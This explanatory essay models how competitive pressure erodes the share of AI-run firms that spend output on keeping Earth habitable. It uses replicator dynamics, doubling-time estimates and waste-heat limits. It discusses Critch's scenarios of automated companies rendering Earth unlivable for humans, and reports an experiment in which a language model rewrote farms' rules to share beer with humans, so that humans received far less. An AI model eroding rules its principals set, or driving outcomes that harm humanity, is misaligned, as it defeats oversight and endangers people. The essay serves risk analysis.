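# How Small Restraint Costs Shrink an AI Firm's Share of a Growing Economy

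## How a restraint cost turns into a falling share

In an AI-run economy, which does not yet exist, artificial intelligence systems would make most of the decisions about what to produce, what to build and whom to trade with. Researchers who study the risks of AI have asked how competition in such an economy would affect habitability, meaning the conditions on Earth that let ordinary humans live without artificial protection. A firm that protects habitability, for example by leaving farmland alone or cleaning up its waste, gives up output that a rival could put into new factories and computers. The rival then grows a little faster, and over time compounding turns the small difference in growth into a large difference in size.

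### The worry

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates the worry with a story about a "Production Web". It begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers, who find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with each other, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything, until the group can run without any company outside it. For a while people benefit because goods are very cheap. Regulators lose track of what is going on. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen, and humans can no longer survive.

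Critch told several versions of the story to show that they all end the same way. In one, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind countries with loose ones. He treats competitive pressure to produce as a control loop, a feedback that keeps the economy on the same course whichever firm or government takes a given step, so shutting down one company would not remove the pressure.

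*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a later version called "unintentional omnicide", where omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. Robots become the main producers and consumers, leaving people as a small group of customers with little money and few votes. Covering farmland with solar panels and machinery then pays better than farming it. Food runs short, and some regions see a rise in pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines. Most of the remaining humans die within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. Machines do kill some violent protesters, so "unintentional" describes the outcome better than every step. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as something to avoid and say it is not inevitable.

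We can't tell from these stories how strong the pressure is. If a firm spends 1% of its output on clean water, its share of the economy might shrink so slowly that nobody notices for a century, or it might be small within a decade.

Both rest on a general argument about selection. Darwin's logic applies to any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits, and multiply at different rates because of those traits. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that families of AI models already replicate through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing resources and capital. If care for humans uses up resources that a system could have spent on spreading, systems with that trait become rarer, even if no machine or owner intends it.

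*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the step from organisms to AI. It traces selfishness to a history of competing for resources, and argues that people instead select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive, even sycophantic. That seems right about a chatbot, whose spread depends on whether people like using it. It applies less to Critch's companies, which sell largely to one another and eventually no longer need to please human customers.

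### Output, growth and odds

In a simple model, a firm is a stock of productive capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. Its output is what that capital produces in a year. The firm can reinvest this output by turning it into more capital, or use it for something else. If each unit of capital yields the same output and the firm reinvests all of it, the capital grows exponentially, by the same proportion every year.

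The growth rate, g, is this yearly proportion, compounded continuously. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g. A firm with g = 0.10 doubles in 6.9 years, and a firm with g = 0.693 doubles in one year.

A firm's share is its size divided by the size of the whole economy. With only two firms it's often easier to work with the odds, the restrained firm's size divided by its rival's. Odds of 1 mean a 50% share, odds of 0.5 a 33% share and odds of 0.25 a 20% share. (To turn odds into a share, divide them by one plus themselves.)

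The restraint cost, c, is the fraction of output that a firm spends on protecting habitability and so cannot reinvest. The restrained firm pays this cost, while its otherwise identical unrestrained rival does not. If the rival reinvests everything and grows at g, the restrained firm reinvests the fraction 1 − c and grows at g(1 − c). With g = 0.10 and a cost of 5%, the restrained firm grows at 0.095 a year and the rival at 0.10.

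### The replicator equation

The standard tool for following shares is the replicator equation, in which a type's share changes in proportion to its own growth rate minus the average growth rate. The equation follows from exponential growth alone and needs no extra assumption from biology. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives a short proof for any number of types. The proof for two firms is as follows.

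Call the restrained firm's size R and the rival's size U, so that the restrained firm's share is x = R/(R + U). Each firm grows in proportion to itself:

dR/dt = g(1 − c)R  and  dU/dt = gU

The quotient rule from school calculus gives the rate of change of the share:

dx/dt = (dR/dt)/(R + U) − R(dR/dt + dU/dt)/(R + U)²

The first term is x times the restrained firm's growth rate. The second is x times the average growth rate, where each firm counts in proportion to its share. So

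dx/dt = x × (own growth rate − average growth rate)

which is the replicator equation. To put the restraint cost in, work out the average: x × g(1 − c) + (1 − x) × g, which simplifies to g(1 − cx). Subtracting that from g(1 − c) leaves −gc(1 − x), and therefore

dx/dt = −gc × x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both firms exist and the cost is above zero, so the restrained firm's share always falls. It falls fastest, in percentage points, when the firms are the same size, because x(1 − x) peaks at one half. If the rival doubles every year and the cost is 5%, the restrained firm loses about 0.87 points a year at a 50% share, but only about 0.31 points a year at 10%.

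Economists were already applying this equation to firms in the 1990s. In *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, Metcalfe (1994) used it to model a population of competing firms. More recently, *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derived the two-type form for capital held by two groups of traders. It noted that the equation does not assume that each trader optimises, since money flows to whatever has been doing well. Critch relies on the same feature when he leaves intention out of his story.

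### How far the odds fall

The replicator equation gives the speed at any moment. For the total loss over a long period it's simpler to go back to the two sizes and divide one by the other. After t years the rival has multiplied by e^(gt) and the restrained firm by e^(g(1−c)t), so

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−gct)

*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) reaches the same expression for any set of types that replicate independently. It notes that the share of the fastest grower tends to 100% and every other share tends to zero, however small the gap in growth rates. A restraint cost of 0.01% therefore has the same outcome as a cost of 50%, only much later.

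Now count time in doublings of the rival. One doubling takes 0.693/g years, so n doublings take 0.693n/g years. Put that in for t, and the g in the exponent cancels:

gct = gc × 0.693n/g = 0.693cn

Since e^(−0.693) is one half, e^(−0.693cn) is 2^(−cn). Hence

odds after n doublings = starting odds × 2^(−cn)

There's a second way to write this. Let G be the growth factor, the number of times larger the rival is at the end than at the start. After n doublings G = 2^n, and 2^(−cn) is the same thing as (2^n)^(−c), so

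odds at the end = starting odds × G^(−c)

The odds halve each time cn goes up by one, which happens every 1/c doublings. A cost of 1% halves them every 100 doublings, a cost of 5% every 20, and a cost of 10% every 10.

The growth rate doesn't affect the final odds, which are the same whether the rival takes twenty years or two thousand to grow a millionfold. Population geneticists do something similar. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) measure time in generations in their version of the two-type equation. Predicting a date does require the growth rate, and estimates of how quickly a machine economy could double vary widely.

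Take two equal firms and a restraint cost of 5%. Both start at size 1.

| Doublings of the rival | Rival's size | Restrained firm's size | Odds | Restrained firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 49.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 724 | 0.71 | 41.4% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 275 billion | 0.25 | 20% |

After the rival has doubled 20 times, the restrained firm has doubled 19 times. If the rival doubles every year, the restrained firm reaches any given size about 5% later, so it passes the millionfold mark after roughly 21 years instead of 20. By year 20, this small delay has reduced the firm's share of the economy from half to a third.

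The formula assumes that firms reinvest continuously, so new capital starts producing more capital at once. If both firms instead reinvest in lumps, once per doubling period, the rival's capital doubles each period while the restrained firm's grows by a factor of 1.95. After 20 periods the odds are (1.95/2)^20, or about 0.60. Slow, lumpy construction therefore softens the loss somewhat, but the loss still compounds.

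### A firm that grows while its share falls

The restrained firm in the table still grows, reaching half a million times its original size by the time its rival has doubled 20 times. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (Schweitzer, 2019) surveys models in which things grow in proportion to their size. It makes the general point that every firm can grow exponentially, but a firm's share rises only if its advantage is above average.

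A falling share threatens habitability mainly when damage grows with the economy's total output, or when a large rival can overrule a smaller firm. In the example, the restrained firm's spending on protection grows 524,288-fold along with its output, but drops from 2.5% to 1.7% of the two firms' combined output. If keeping Earth habitable takes a fixed amount of work, that spending is soon more than enough. If damage grows in step with total output, protection spending per unit of damage has fallen by a third and keeps falling.

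The loss also depends entirely on the difference between the firms' growth rates. If restraint slows both by 5%, both grow at 0.95g and the shares never change. If it slows one by 6% and the other by 5%, the odds halve only once every 95 doublings of the faster firm. A firm therefore loses much less share under a rule that binds everybody than it does by acting alone.

From outside, the process would look like good economic news, because growth would speed up. Baez shows that when each type's growth rate is constant, the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates. With two firms of equal size and a 5% restraint cost, the economy initially grows at 0.975g, and its growth rate rises slowly towards g as the restrained firm's share falls.

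*Interactive Alignment* (2026), by the Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang, presents the published model closest to this one. In it, AI farmers brew beer, send some of it to humans and invest the rest in expanding. New farms go to the farmers in proportion to what they invest. Using the replicator equation, Chassang finds that farmers who share unconditionally cannot hold out against selfish newcomers. He also ran the game with a language model making the decisions for 100 farms, each starting with a written rule to return at least half of its beer to humans. Over 100 rounds, humans received 13.9% of the beer.

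This supports the direction of the result more than its size. Giving away half is a far heavier burden than 5%. The language model also rewrote the farms' rules during the game, and each round a farm had a one-in-four chance of having one of its principles replaced from scratch. Part of the decline therefore came from rules getting lost or watered down, rather than from generous farms being outgrown. The number of farms was also fixed, so one farmer could expand only where another's farm had died.

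### What the derivation assumes

The formula G^(−c) rests on six assumptions. Some of them are generous to the restrained firm and some are harsh.

The cost is a constant percentage of output. A firm might instead face a fixed cost, such as that of leaving a certain stretch of farmland alone, but this would become trivial once the firm had doubled twenty times.

Both firms reinvest all their output except what restraint costs. Real firms also pay owners and replace worn-out equipment, so a restraint cost of 5% of output lowers their growth rate by more than 5%. Suppose capital yields 30% a year and wears out at 10% a year. The rival grows at 20%. The restrained firm has 28.5% to reinvest before the same 10% wear, so it grows at 18.5%, a rate 7.5% lower than the rival's.

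Returns are constant, so a unit of capital yields as much in a huge firm as in a small one. If larger firms grew proportionally faster, a head start could outweigh a restraint cost, as in the "autocatalytic" case that Bratus and colleagues analyse, where the winner depends on starting share as well as speed. With diminishing returns, by contrast, as in the saturating growth that Schweitzer describes, each firm slows down as it nears its own ceiling. If the restraint cost takes 5% off the restrained firm's initial growth rate and changes nothing else, the odds then settle at 0.95.

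The firms grow independently. Neither buys from the other, takes the other's land or pays taxes that end up with the other. This is a strange way to model the Production Web, whose companies mostly trade with each other. The assumption simplifies the algebra, and it rules out an unrestrained firm crowding out its rival or the two sharing their gains.

The restrained firm gains nothing from its restraint because customers don't prefer it, governments don't fine its rival, and a ruined Earth doesn't harm the rival. A benefit that reaches everyone would not help either, since, as Lo and Zhao observe, a lineage that serves humans bears the cost while its competitors share in the result. Only a reward aimed at the restrained firm would improve its chances against the rival.

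Finally, the formula leaves out luck by holding growth rates constant. In Schweitzer's version with random growth, nobody can pick the winner at the outset. Over 20 doublings, a 5% cost sets a firm back by one doubling, and a single good invention or failed investment could easily change its position by more than that. Luck would hide the cost for a long time but wouldn't cancel it, because the restraint penalty, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to time, while the typical spread from independent random shocks grows only with the square root of time.

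## Share loss at estimated doubling times

Calculating how long the loss of share takes requires a doubling time, and published estimates for a machine economy range from a few days to more than twenty years. The comparison of these estimates below assumes that a restrained firm and an unrestrained rival start at equal size and make up the whole economy.

### From doublings to years

The restrained firm's odds halve every 1/c doublings of the rival, so its share falls from 50% to 33% after 1/c doublings. A share of 10% means odds of 1/9. The odds after n doublings are 2^(−cn), and setting this equal to 1/9 gives cn = log₂ 9 = 3.17, so n = 3.17/c. A share of 1% means odds of 1/99, which takes (log₂ 99)/c = 6.63/c doublings. With a cost of 1%, the share falls to 33% after 100 doublings, 10% after 317 and 1% after 663.

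Multiplying by the doubling time turns them into years:

| Restraint cost | Share falls from 50% to | Doubling every week | Every month | Every year | Every two years | Every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 19 | 83 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61 | 264 | 3,170 | 6,340 | 72,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 127 | 552 | 6,630 | 13,260 | 152,500 |
| 1% | 33% | 1.9 | 8.3 | 100 | 200 | 2,300 |
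| 1% | 10% | 6.1 | 26 | 317 | 634 | 7,290 |
| 1% | 1% | 12.7 | 55 | 663 | 1,326 | 15,200 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 20 | 40 | 460 |
| 5% | 10% | 1.2 | 5.3 | 63 | 127 | 1,460 |
| 5% | 1% | 2.5 | 11 | 133 | 265 | 3,050 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 230 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 32 | 63 | 729 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.3 | 5.5 | 66 | 133 | 1,520 |

A firm that gives up 1% of what it could have reinvested, for example to keep water clean, takes a century to fall from half the economy to a third if its rival doubles every year. The same drop takes about eight years if the rival doubles every month, less than two if it doubles every week, and more than two thousand at today's pace of growth. In each case the rival must double about a hundred times, which would multiply its size by about 10^30, so physical limits may well stop it first.

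### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast the US economy could grow if machines did all the work and technology otherwise stayed the same. A shortage of workers now holds growth back. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive price.) If factories could also build their workers, growth would instead depend on how quickly machines, buildings and power plants can produce more of themselves.

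The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests all its output. Binder computes it from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the steel and plastic that go into a dollar's worth of cars. He uses the 2017 US tables, split into 398 industries, with government figures on the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. He takes the hours that factories actually run from a Census Bureau survey. He also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, since private industry couldn't operate without them.

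Every industry's output then has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in making their products, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. Consumption and exports are zero. Binder solves for the single rate g at which all 398 industries can grow, and for the mix of industries that makes this possible. That mix is very different from that of the present US economy. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

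As an example of the equation, take an economy with one industry, where a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and needs a dollar of capital to produce. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the economy grows at 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. A firm that gives up 5 cents from every dollar of sales has 45 cents left to invest, a tenth less, so it belongs in the 10% rows of the table above.

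Binder starts with free labour, then removes other obstacles one at a time. He does this for several levels of factory use. The two most important are "emergency" use, which means wartime-style operation day and night with ordinary stops for maintenance, and the theoretical maximum, in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects a robot economy to fall between them.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year, emergency use | Growth rate per year, 168 hours a week |
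|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The cost of robots and computers makes surprisingly little difference to the growth rate. At a wage of $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $30,000 to build earns back its price in about six weeks. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain to calculate that a $425,000 server installation can replace about 130 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so this figure is very uncertain. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half.

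He doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, though some energy sources would slow growth more than this doubling does.

Construction lags reduce the growth rate the most. Steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, capital tied up in a two-year building project misses more than one doubling. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The final growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 per year give doubling times of 14 months (0.693/0.59 = 1.17 years) and about 9 months (0.693/0.95 = 0.73 years).

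At these rates, a 5% restraint cost reduces a firm's share from 50% to 33% in 15 to 23 years, and a 1% cost does so in 73 to 117 years. Both ranges assume that nobody consumes any of the output. When Binder instead uses a standard savings model to set how much people consume, the doubling times lengthen to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

The result isn't specific to American industry. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, the rates at current factory use ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54.

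### Objections to annual doubling

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by someone with more than three years' experience of putting AI into chip factories, argues that chip production might grow more slowly than everything else. The author guesses that AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years, which would shorten its doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. If chip production limited everything else to the same growth rate, a firm with a 5% restraint cost would take more than 80 years to fall from a 50% share to 33%.

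Readers raised the same point under *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of Binder's calculation. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more plants can compensate for long waits. He also admitted that he might have missed a bottleneck because his tables group chips into a larger industry. One reader thought the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling, and a model of steady growth doesn't rule that out.

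Another reader asked who would want to buy a car every other day. Consumers buy very little in Binder's economy, where factories mostly supply other factories. The companies in Critch's Production Web similarly trade with each other. Arms races between states could also absorb almost any quantity of goods. Even so, somebody has to keep choosing expansion over consumption, and nobody can tell from an input-output table whether they will. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

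Measured growth in robot production offers a partial check on Binder's range. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that output of robotic arms was doubling every eight years and output of four-legged robots every ten months. They also looked at sudden surges in demand, such as the one for US aircraft in the Second World War, when production growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. They estimate that a comparable surge could make output of established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months, with humans still running the factories. That is close to Binder's range, but a single product can grow by drawing steel and workers away from other uses, which a whole economy cannot do.

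### Estimates of days, weeks or a month

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar starting point by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In 2022, US manufacturing added value worth about half of its physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each would do so in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human mental work lower it to about one. They describe the work as a rough research note and sound less sure in its appendix, which ends with a doubling time of "a few years".

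Davidson and Hadshar's much faster figures concern a later stage. As manufacturers gain experience, costs fall, and if robots cost half as much to make, a given stock of robots can double in half the time. From past cost declines in chemicals, energy and other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They base their upper limit on speed on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might double at similar speeds. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

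Fruit flies show that small, complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence that a whole industrial system can. A fruit fly grows by eating ready-made organic matter, and it doesn't have to build mines, power stations or chip factories. The figures in the weekly column therefore depend on technology that nobody has built.

The economist Robin Hanson has long studied a different kind of machine economy, in which the workers are brain emulations, or computer copies of scanned human brains. Firms could copy these workers as fast as they could build the hardware, so labour would no longer limit growth. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson guessed that this economy might double about every month. He based this partly on the arrival of farming and later of industry, each of which made the world economy double many times faster than before, though two past jumps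 are weak evidence for the size of a third. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists an earlier model of his, from 2001, among the estimates that put the doubling time at roughly a year. A 1% cost would take 317 years to reduce a 50% share to 10% if the economy doubled every year, but only 26 years if it doubled every month.

### The slow view

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to yearly growth at best. Binder cites an analysis by a Nobel laureate that put AI's contribution to US output at about 1% over a decade, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Raising annual growth from 3% to 3.1% shortens an economy's doubling time from 23.1 years to 22.4. With growth this slow, even a 10% restraint cost would take 230 years to reduce a firm's share of the economy from half to a third.

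Binder objects that the analysis reaches its low figure by assuming AI will do little more for the next decade than it could do in 2023. But sceptics have other arguments. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the sceptic points out that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution have not set it off. He grants that some Asian economies grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and he leaves some chance of it happening again. At a steady 10% a year, compounded continuously, the economy doubles every 6.9 years, and a firm with a 5% cost takes 139 years to fall to a one-third share.

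The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes the mathematics instead. It predicts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but argues that forecasts of explosive growth are too high by orders of magnitude because they rely on the "AK" model, in which output is proportional to capital. The formula for the odds makes the same assumption. If each new machine adds less output than the one before, both the growth forecasts and the share loss calculated from them are too high.

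How much share the restrained firm loses depends heavily on whether any work will still need people. Binder considers an economy in which humans must do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, over which a 5% restraint cost lowers a firm's share from 50% to only 46%. Binder expects AI to automate the remaining task by then, in which case the firm's share would keep falling. Otherwise, growth slows to the pace of the human workforce and the firm keeps nearly all of its share.

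Binder describes the slow forecast as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen. Since the Production Web consists of companies that run without people, the 23-year column mostly describes the period before such an economy exists, unless a shortage of chips or something else holds that economy back. Once machines do nearly all the work, a doubling time of one to two years seems the most reasonable assumption, because growth at that rate requires no new technology beyond the automation itself.

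### When doubling times shorten

Each column of the table assumes a fixed doubling time, but a real machine economy would probably start slowly and speed up. In that case, one can find the date of a loss by calculating how many doublings it takes and adding up their lengths.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly the economy could double. The US makes far too few machines and metals to switch to rapid growth immediately, so Binder models the change industry by industry, holding consumption at its present level. He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. With emergency use of factories and no construction lags, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and reaches eight times its starting level after 4.9. Later doublings take about a year each.

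With a 5% restraint cost, a firm's share falls from 50% to 33% over 20 doublings, which take about 22 years. The first three take 4.9 years and the other seventeen take about 17. After five years the restrained firm would still hold 47% of the economy, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the loss from restraint was tolerable.

A late start reduces a firm's share far more than a small restraint cost does. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A firm with a 5% restraint cost would take 40 years to fall that far behind an otherwise equal rival. If protecting habitability delays a firm's first robot factories by two years, perhaps because the firm waits for an environmental review, the delay could reduce its share more than decades of spending on clean air.

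Davidson and Hadshar's acceleration works in the opposite direction. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, the next three a quarter of a year each, and so on. Each group of three then takes half as long as the one before (3 years, 1.5 years, 0.75 years and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 years. That is impossible, so the schedule needs a minimum doubling time. With a minimum of one week, the first 18 doublings take 5.9 years and each one after that takes a week.

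Here are both schedules next to steady annual doubling, with the years that a 50% share takes to fall to 33%:

| Restraint cost | Doublings needed | Steady annual doubling | Slow start, then annual | Speeding up to weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 102 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 22 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 12 | 5.4 |

Under steady annual doubling, a firm that cuts its restraint cost from 10% to 5% delays the fall of its share to a third by ten years. When growth speeds up to weekly doubling, the same cut delays it by only about seven months. The date then depends mostly on when growth accelerates and much less on how much the firm gives up to protect habitability.

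The last column also assumes that both firms get better technology at the same time. If each firm learned only from its own production, the restrained firm would reach every improvement later than its rival and lose share faster than the table shows.

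## How many doublings fit within Earth's limits

At a restraint cost of 1%, the odds halve only once every 100 doublings of the rival. Earth cannot supply the energy for anywhere near 100 doublings. An economy that runs on energy must stop growing when it reaches the limit of its energy supply or its waste heat makes the planet too hot. The number of doublings left before that point limits how much share a restrained firm can lose.

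### From today's energy use to the Sun's output

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, which is about 19 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) running continuously, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses 633 exajoules, or 20 TW, and the calculations below start from 20 TW.

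Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of 173,000 TW, according to the US Department of Energy (2016). Multiplying NASA Earth Observatory's figure for sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, by the area of the disc Earth presents to the Sun, about 127 trillion square metres, gives the same result. The Sun's total output is about 380 trillion TW, based on Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 12 × 10^15 exajoules a year.

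The number of doublings between today's use and a ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

all sunlight reaching Earth: log₂(173,000/20) = log₂ 8,650 = 13.1

the Sun's whole output: log₂(380 trillion/20) = log₂(19 trillion) = 44.1

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, yet capturing all of it would add only 31 doublings.

These counts assume that output grows at the same rate as energy use, but in the past it has grown faster. The Energy Institute notes that over 75 years energy demand rose sixfold while the world economy grew 14-fold, which is 2.6 doublings of energy for 3.8 of output. At the same ratio, 13 doublings of energy would support about 19 of output. Some of the past gain came from wasting less energy, which has a limit. The think tank Ember estimates in the same review that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, so even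 perfect conversion would only triple the useful energy, adding 1.6 doublings. Computing has more room to improve. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that computers give off orders of magnitude more heat than the theoretical minimum.

### Waste heat

Heat would endanger people well before an economy captured all the sunlight reaching Earth. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, however efficient its machines are. Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

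Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from a simple balance between the heat that arrives and the heat that leaves. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat/absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, about 15°C. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, an average of 238 watts for every square metre of its surface. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. After ten doublings it would be 41 watts, and the formula gives a warming of 11.7°C.

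How much warming people could survive is less certain than the physics. Balbi and Lingam take 6°C as one threshold because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of this size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. By their formula, waste heat would cause this much warming at about 10,400 TW, nine doublings from now. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, base their limits on how much heat mammals can physically endure. They put the limit at 7°C for the tropics (12,000 TW, or 9.2 doublings away) and 12°C for the planet as a whole (22,000 TW, or 10.1 doublings away). Because the scale counts doublings, a twofold error in how much heat people can tolerate would move the limit by only one doubling.

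Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at the boiling point of water, 14.4 doublings away. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, objects that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith's equations also start from the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases, about −18°C. If they started from 15°C instead, Earth would reach the boiling point one doubling sooner.

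The heat balance is crude and probably underestimates warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat by 2100, while detailed climate simulations predict 0.44 to 0.54°C. The heat balance also leaves out carbon dioxide. Greenhouse gases now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat adds, so an economy that grew by burning coal would make Earth dangerous much sooner. Waste heat would still limit growth even if the economy emitted no carbon.

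Solar power raises the heat limit slightly. A black panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected, and Balbi and Lingam calculate the added heat at about 30% of the power it collects. Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they redirect energy that was already flowing through the climate, which is a fair description of today's solar farms but not of solar power at planetary scale. For an economy run entirely on black panels, Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that warming reaches 12°C at 69,000 TW, when panels cover 40% of the planet. This is less than two doublings beyond the limit for other sources. Using all 173,000 TW of sunlight would require covering the whole planet, which would warm it by about 27°C and leave no open ground for farming.

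A fuel shortage won't be the first limit on economic growth either. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, for at least 27 doublings. An economy running on fusion would overheat Earth long before it used up that deuterium.

### The share left at each ceiling

A ceiling on growth sets the growth factor G. If two firms start equal, the ratio of the restrained firm's share to the other's is then G^(−c). The restrained firm's share at each ceiling is roughly as follows.

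| Ceiling | Energy use (TW) | Doublings from today | Share at 1% cost | At 5% cost | At 10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 10,400 | 9.0 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12°C | 22,000 | 10.1 | 48% | 41% | 33% |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 13.1 | 48% | 39% | 29% |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44.1 | 42% | 18% | 4% |

The 48% figure for all sunlight reaching Earth comes from 2^(−0.01 × 13.1) = 0.913, and 0.913/1.913 = 0.477. The table uses the same number of doublings for the rival as for the whole economy. The rival would have to double slightly more times to make up for the slower firm, but correcting for this lowers the 29% figure by only about one percentage point.

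On Earth, a small restraint cost barely changes a firm's share of the economy. A firm would have to give up about 7.7% of its growth (1/13) to fall from a 50% share to 33% within 13 doublings, and about 24% (3.17/13) to fall to 10%.

As before, the doubling time has no effect on these shares. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the economy reaches their boiling-point limit in 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and in 67 years at 15%. With a 1% restraint cost, the restrained firm keeps 47.5% in both cases, because it loses share faster when the economy grows faster, but for fewer years.

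The doubling time determines when growth would reach Earth's limits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, concludes that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block such growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. The economy could grow 500-fold before waste heat warmed Earth by 6°C, which leaves plenty of room for explosive growth to begin. But if an automated economy of today's size doubled every one to two years, as Binder's estimates suggest, it would use up that room in 9 to 18 years.

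### Share and absolute scale

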